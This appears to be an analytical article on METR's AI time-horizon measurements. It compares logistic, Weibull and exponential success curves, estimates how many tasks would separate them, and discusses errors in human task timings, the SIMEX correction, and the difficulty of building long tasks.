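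METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the result to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper limits of the intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are both far beyond the longest task, so they depend on how the logistic formula continues past 30 hours. A different curve could give different limits from the same results.

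### Contests between the curves

Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 AI models, and the Bayesian information criterion favoured the logistic for seven and the Weibull for the other seven. Both curves have two parameters, so the criterion penalises them equally and the comparison depends only on how closely each curve fits the data. Hamilton's joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic.

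Barry's comparison for METR tested the curves' predictions rather than how closely they fit the data. For each agent and task family, Barry refitted the curve without that agent's results on the family, predicted those results, and measured the error. Leaving out the whole family prevents a curve from scoring well merely because it was fitted to a nearly identical task. The logistic with a shared slope did best on both measures of error, the squared difference and the log-likelihood, but the Weibull, local regression and most of the other logistic fits were about as good.

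Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison between the two logistic fits on 12 measures, and the shared-slope fit did better on 11. The exception was a measure of 50% horizons that weighted every task equally. Their own spline fits did better than both, but the fits were nearly identical for the strongest agents, for which the choice of fit matters most on long tasks. Neither the original comparison nor theirs included the exponential.

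In January 2026, before either test, METR wrote that a flexible curve that could only fall as tasks got longer would be better than its two-parameter logistic. It had kept the logistic partly because the 80% horizon was originally something of an afterthought, and partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand. But separate splines for each agent later did no better than the shared slope.

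These tests are weak for long tasks because about 86% of METR's tasks take less than 8 hours, so a good average score mostly reflects lengths at which the curves agree. Leaving out a task family also rarely requires extrapolation, because other tasks of similar length usually remain. A more demanding test would fit each curve to tasks under 4 hours and score its predictions for tasks of 8 hours or more.

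One of Nguyen and Fithian's measures scores a 50% horizon by adding a half-point penalty for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. Every task in METR's collection is shorter than 40 hours, so a fit that puts an agent's horizon at 40 hours gets the same score as one that puts it at 400 hours.

The success curves score alike because most tasks are short, and Moss's four growth trends are similarly hard to tell apart. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, their scores for predicting left-out data differ by about six points at most.

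### How many tasks would separate the curves

Suppose the logistic curve is correct and an evaluator knows the invented agent's 50% and 80% horizons exactly. The agent attempts each task once, and the tasks are unrelated. The next table gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of rejecting one of the other curves at the 5% significance level.

| Human time | Tasks needed to reject the Weibull | Tasks needed to reject the exponential |
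|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | about 2,400 | about 120 |
| 24 hours | about 310 | 25 |
| 30 hours | about 200 | 18 |
| 60 hours | about 70 | 11 |
| 120 hours | about 47 | 18 |

METR has five tasks of 16 hours or more, which is fewer than any number in the table. Rejecting the exponential takes relatively few tasks because it predicts almost no successes at 60 hours, so even one success would be strong evidence against it. At 120 hours the number of tasks needed rises again because successes become rare under the logistic curve too.

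If repeated attempts are as closely correlated as GPT-5's (ρ ≈ 0.7), running the agent six times on each task would reduce these numbers by only about a quarter, so adding new tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the horizons exactly and can adjust a curve's shape to fit unexpected results. For instance, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.45 matches the invented agent's logistic curve at both 6 and 60 hours. The two differ on one-hour tasks, where the Weibull predicts 73% success and the logistic 80%, but detecting that difference would take about 330 one-hour tasks. Long tasks can therefore distinguish the curves only if the evaluator also has enough short tasks to constrain their shapes.

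The exponential has no shape parameter to adjust, so one-hour tasks provide more direct evidence against it. It predicts 89% success on these tasks, compared with 80% for the logistic, and about 120 such tasks would be enough to reject it. This helps explain why Hamilton could find κ below 1 for every AI model while the logistic and the Weibull remained tied.

For very short tasks, Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. An agent with that failure rate would fail only once, on average, in 10,000 tasks. The invented agent would fail one-minute tasks more often, 1.0% of the time under the logistic and 1.7% under the Weibull, but separating those rates would still take about 3,100 tasks. If one task in 100 were broken, the failure rate would rise by about 1 percentage point, which is more than the 0.7-point difference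 between the curves.

Testing weaker agents partly makes up for the shortage of long tasks. Ten times the 50% horizon is 60 hours for the invented agent, but only about an hour for GPT-4o, whose horizon is five or six minutes on METR's current software. Hamilton noted that the two fits for GPT-4o already differ greatly in relative terms at 103 minutes. The results still did not show which curve fits better, because both predict few successes at that length. Using weak agents also requires assuming that stronger agents have curves of the same shape. In addition, many of the tasks around a weak agent's horizon take humans 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which human time only weakly predicts difficulty.

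### Errors in human times

The numbers in that table assume that the human times are exact. Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several contractors had completed, and from tasks for which METR had both an advance estimate and a measured time. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single contractor's time. Averaging several contractors' times reduces the error further. Most long tasks have only an estimate, so the errors are largest for long tasks, where there is also the least data.

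Errors in estimated task lengths also tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose the true lengths of tasks centre on one hour, with about two thirds between 8 minutes and 7 hours 20 minutes. Tasks of about 12 hours are then much more common than tasks of 48 hours, so a task estimated at 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimated shorter task than an underestimated longer one. With errors of the size Barry found, its true length would typically be about 12 hours. If four contractors had completed the task in an average of 24 hours, the best guess of its true length would be about 21 hours.

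An agent that solves such tasks gets credit for 24-hour tasks even though many take only 12 hours, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Errors in the recorded times lower the 80% horizon, however. Suppose half of the tasks recorded at one hour really take 15 minutes and half take four hours. The invented agent would pass 92% of the shorter tasks and 58% of the longer ones, or 75% overall, instead of the 80% it would achieve if they all took an hour. Because its success rate was already high, the shorter tasks raise it by less than the longer tasks lower it.

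The same errors can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. The agent in the next table has a constant hazard and a half-life of 6 hours, but each task's true length varies around its recorded length as much as Barry found for estimates.

| Recorded human time | Exponential, exact times | Exponential, estimated times | Weibull (κ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 84% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 48% | 50% |
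| 24 hours | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| 60 hours | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

At 60 hours, nearly all the agent's successes would come from tasks that were much shorter than estimated. An evaluator who trusted the estimates would see success rates close to the Weibull's and conclude that the hazard falls with length. So the 11 outcomes that should be enough to reject the exponential at 60 hours are enough only if people have timed the tasks.

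### Correcting for the errors

As a simple check, Barry capped the recorded task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths cannot fully explain the long horizons. But with the cap, any horizon above 8 hours is an extrapolation.

Barry's other check is SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), the correction behind the earlier table of fits for Opus 4.6. Barry multiplied the human times by random errors of the estimated size, leaving the very short SWAA tasks alone, and refitted the curves to 200 altered copies of the data at each of several error levels. If λ is the amount of added error, with λ = 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain, Barry assumed that the average horizon follows

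H(λ) = H(0) × e^(bλ)

and estimated b from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 then removes the original error, at least in principle.

For the standard logistic fit to Opus 4.6, this correction reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the same formula, doubling the error would raise the horizon by about 56% on average. Individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing those changes gives a correction of zero to 60%, the range Barry could not rule out.

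SIMEX treats errors on different tasks as independent. Errors that affect all tasks in the same direction are harder to detect, and they are the main subject of ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis. If every human time were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR introduces an error of this kind by leaving out failed human attempts, and counting them raises horizons by 28–47%.

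That correction raises the estimate, while Barry's lowers it. Barry judged that random errors inflate the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 enough to justify cutting it by 25–40%. If the two corrections multiply, the result is between 23% below METR's figure and 10% above it. The standard estimate could therefore be roughly right even though both criticisms of it are sound.

Doubling times changed by less than 10%, as expected when an error multiplies every horizon by about the same number. An error that grows with task length would be an exception. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving harder tasks to stronger contractors, but this cannot be tested with the published data. Suppose ordinary contractors would need 16 hours for tasks recorded at 8 hours, while the one-minute tasks were recorded correctly. The measured rise in horizon from one minute to 8 hours would then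 really be almost ten doublings instead of almost nine, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one.

### How much a few tasks can matter

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and the results for Opus 4.6 support this. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five that remain from RE-Bench. The 40% drop in the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 when Barry left out the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better on four problems than Opus 4.5 had:

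| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a chat version of a small language model | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict results from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

These problems reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at in other tests. Its high scores appear to be legitimate, but they are evidence about only one kind of long task. If METR had built five long tasks of another kind, the agent's measured horizon could have been several hours shorter.

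Barry also applied SIMEX to the private tasks alone. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes with the standard logistic and 5 hours 13 minutes with the Weibull. The 80% horizons were 61 and 67 minutes, respectively. Removing the public tasks changed the corrected logistic's 50% horizon by more than two hours, far more than the seven-minute difference between the curves. Their close agreement is reassuring about the 50% and 80% horizons, but their predictions for 60-hour tasks are still as far apart as before.

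The growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR changed its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for agents released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The two trends also cover somewhat different agents. Even so, a change of about a fifth is larger than any ErnestScribbler found by varying how human times were treated.

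### Why long tasks are hard to build

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Three successful attempts at each of 70 tasks that take 60 hours would require 12,600 hours of paid work, not counting failed attempts. That is about five times the total hours for METR's 2025 paper, in which only about half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Estimating how long tasks take people costs much less, but it reintroduces the errors that make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

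Work that is long in the sense METR intends is also hard to find. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several workers because each action depends on the ones before it. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another. But a team can often work on the parts of a month-long software project at the same time, and may even benefit from a written plan that separates them. Projects that would take one person years almost always consist of smaller milestones.

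METR's definition excludes collections of unrelated shorter tasks, but much long work resembles such a collection. Which tasks an evaluator excludes could therefore decide which curve fits best. If a 160-hour task consisted of 20 independent eight-hour parts that all had to succeed, the invented agent would complete it about once in 11 million attempts, even though its logistic curve predicts a 7% success rate. Its chances would be far better if the parts were equally easy for the agent, or if it could check and redo each one. The way people build new long tasks therefore helps determine the shape of the missing part of the curve.

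Cotra suggests that if long projects divide cleanly enough, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who don't understand the whole might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how many days a large team would need, so that work that is easy to divide wouldn't count as long.

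### METR's November 2026 tasks

In March 2026, Cotra thought METR might struggle to build software tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. That November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, with a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It has separate appendices on estimating difficulty and timing people, and on diagnostics for the horizons. According to Faisal, the new collection includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

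Longer tasks let an evaluator measure longer horizons, but telling the curves apart requires tasks that are long relative to the agent's own horizon. For the invented agent, 60-hour tasks are ten times the horizon, and about 70 of them would distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull. If GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks of about a working week, has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the equivalent tasks would take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. It may therefore be no easier to tell which curve fits the newest agents than it was for Opus 4.6 on the older collection.

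The new tasks could be more informative about older agents. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours, so tasks of little more than a working week would be ten times its horizon. Running it on several dozen such tasks, with human times measured instead of estimated, would test the curves where their predictions differ. Using an older agent would also avoid having to keep up with AI progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading agent's horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a task that was ten times as long as the horizon would only match it a year later.
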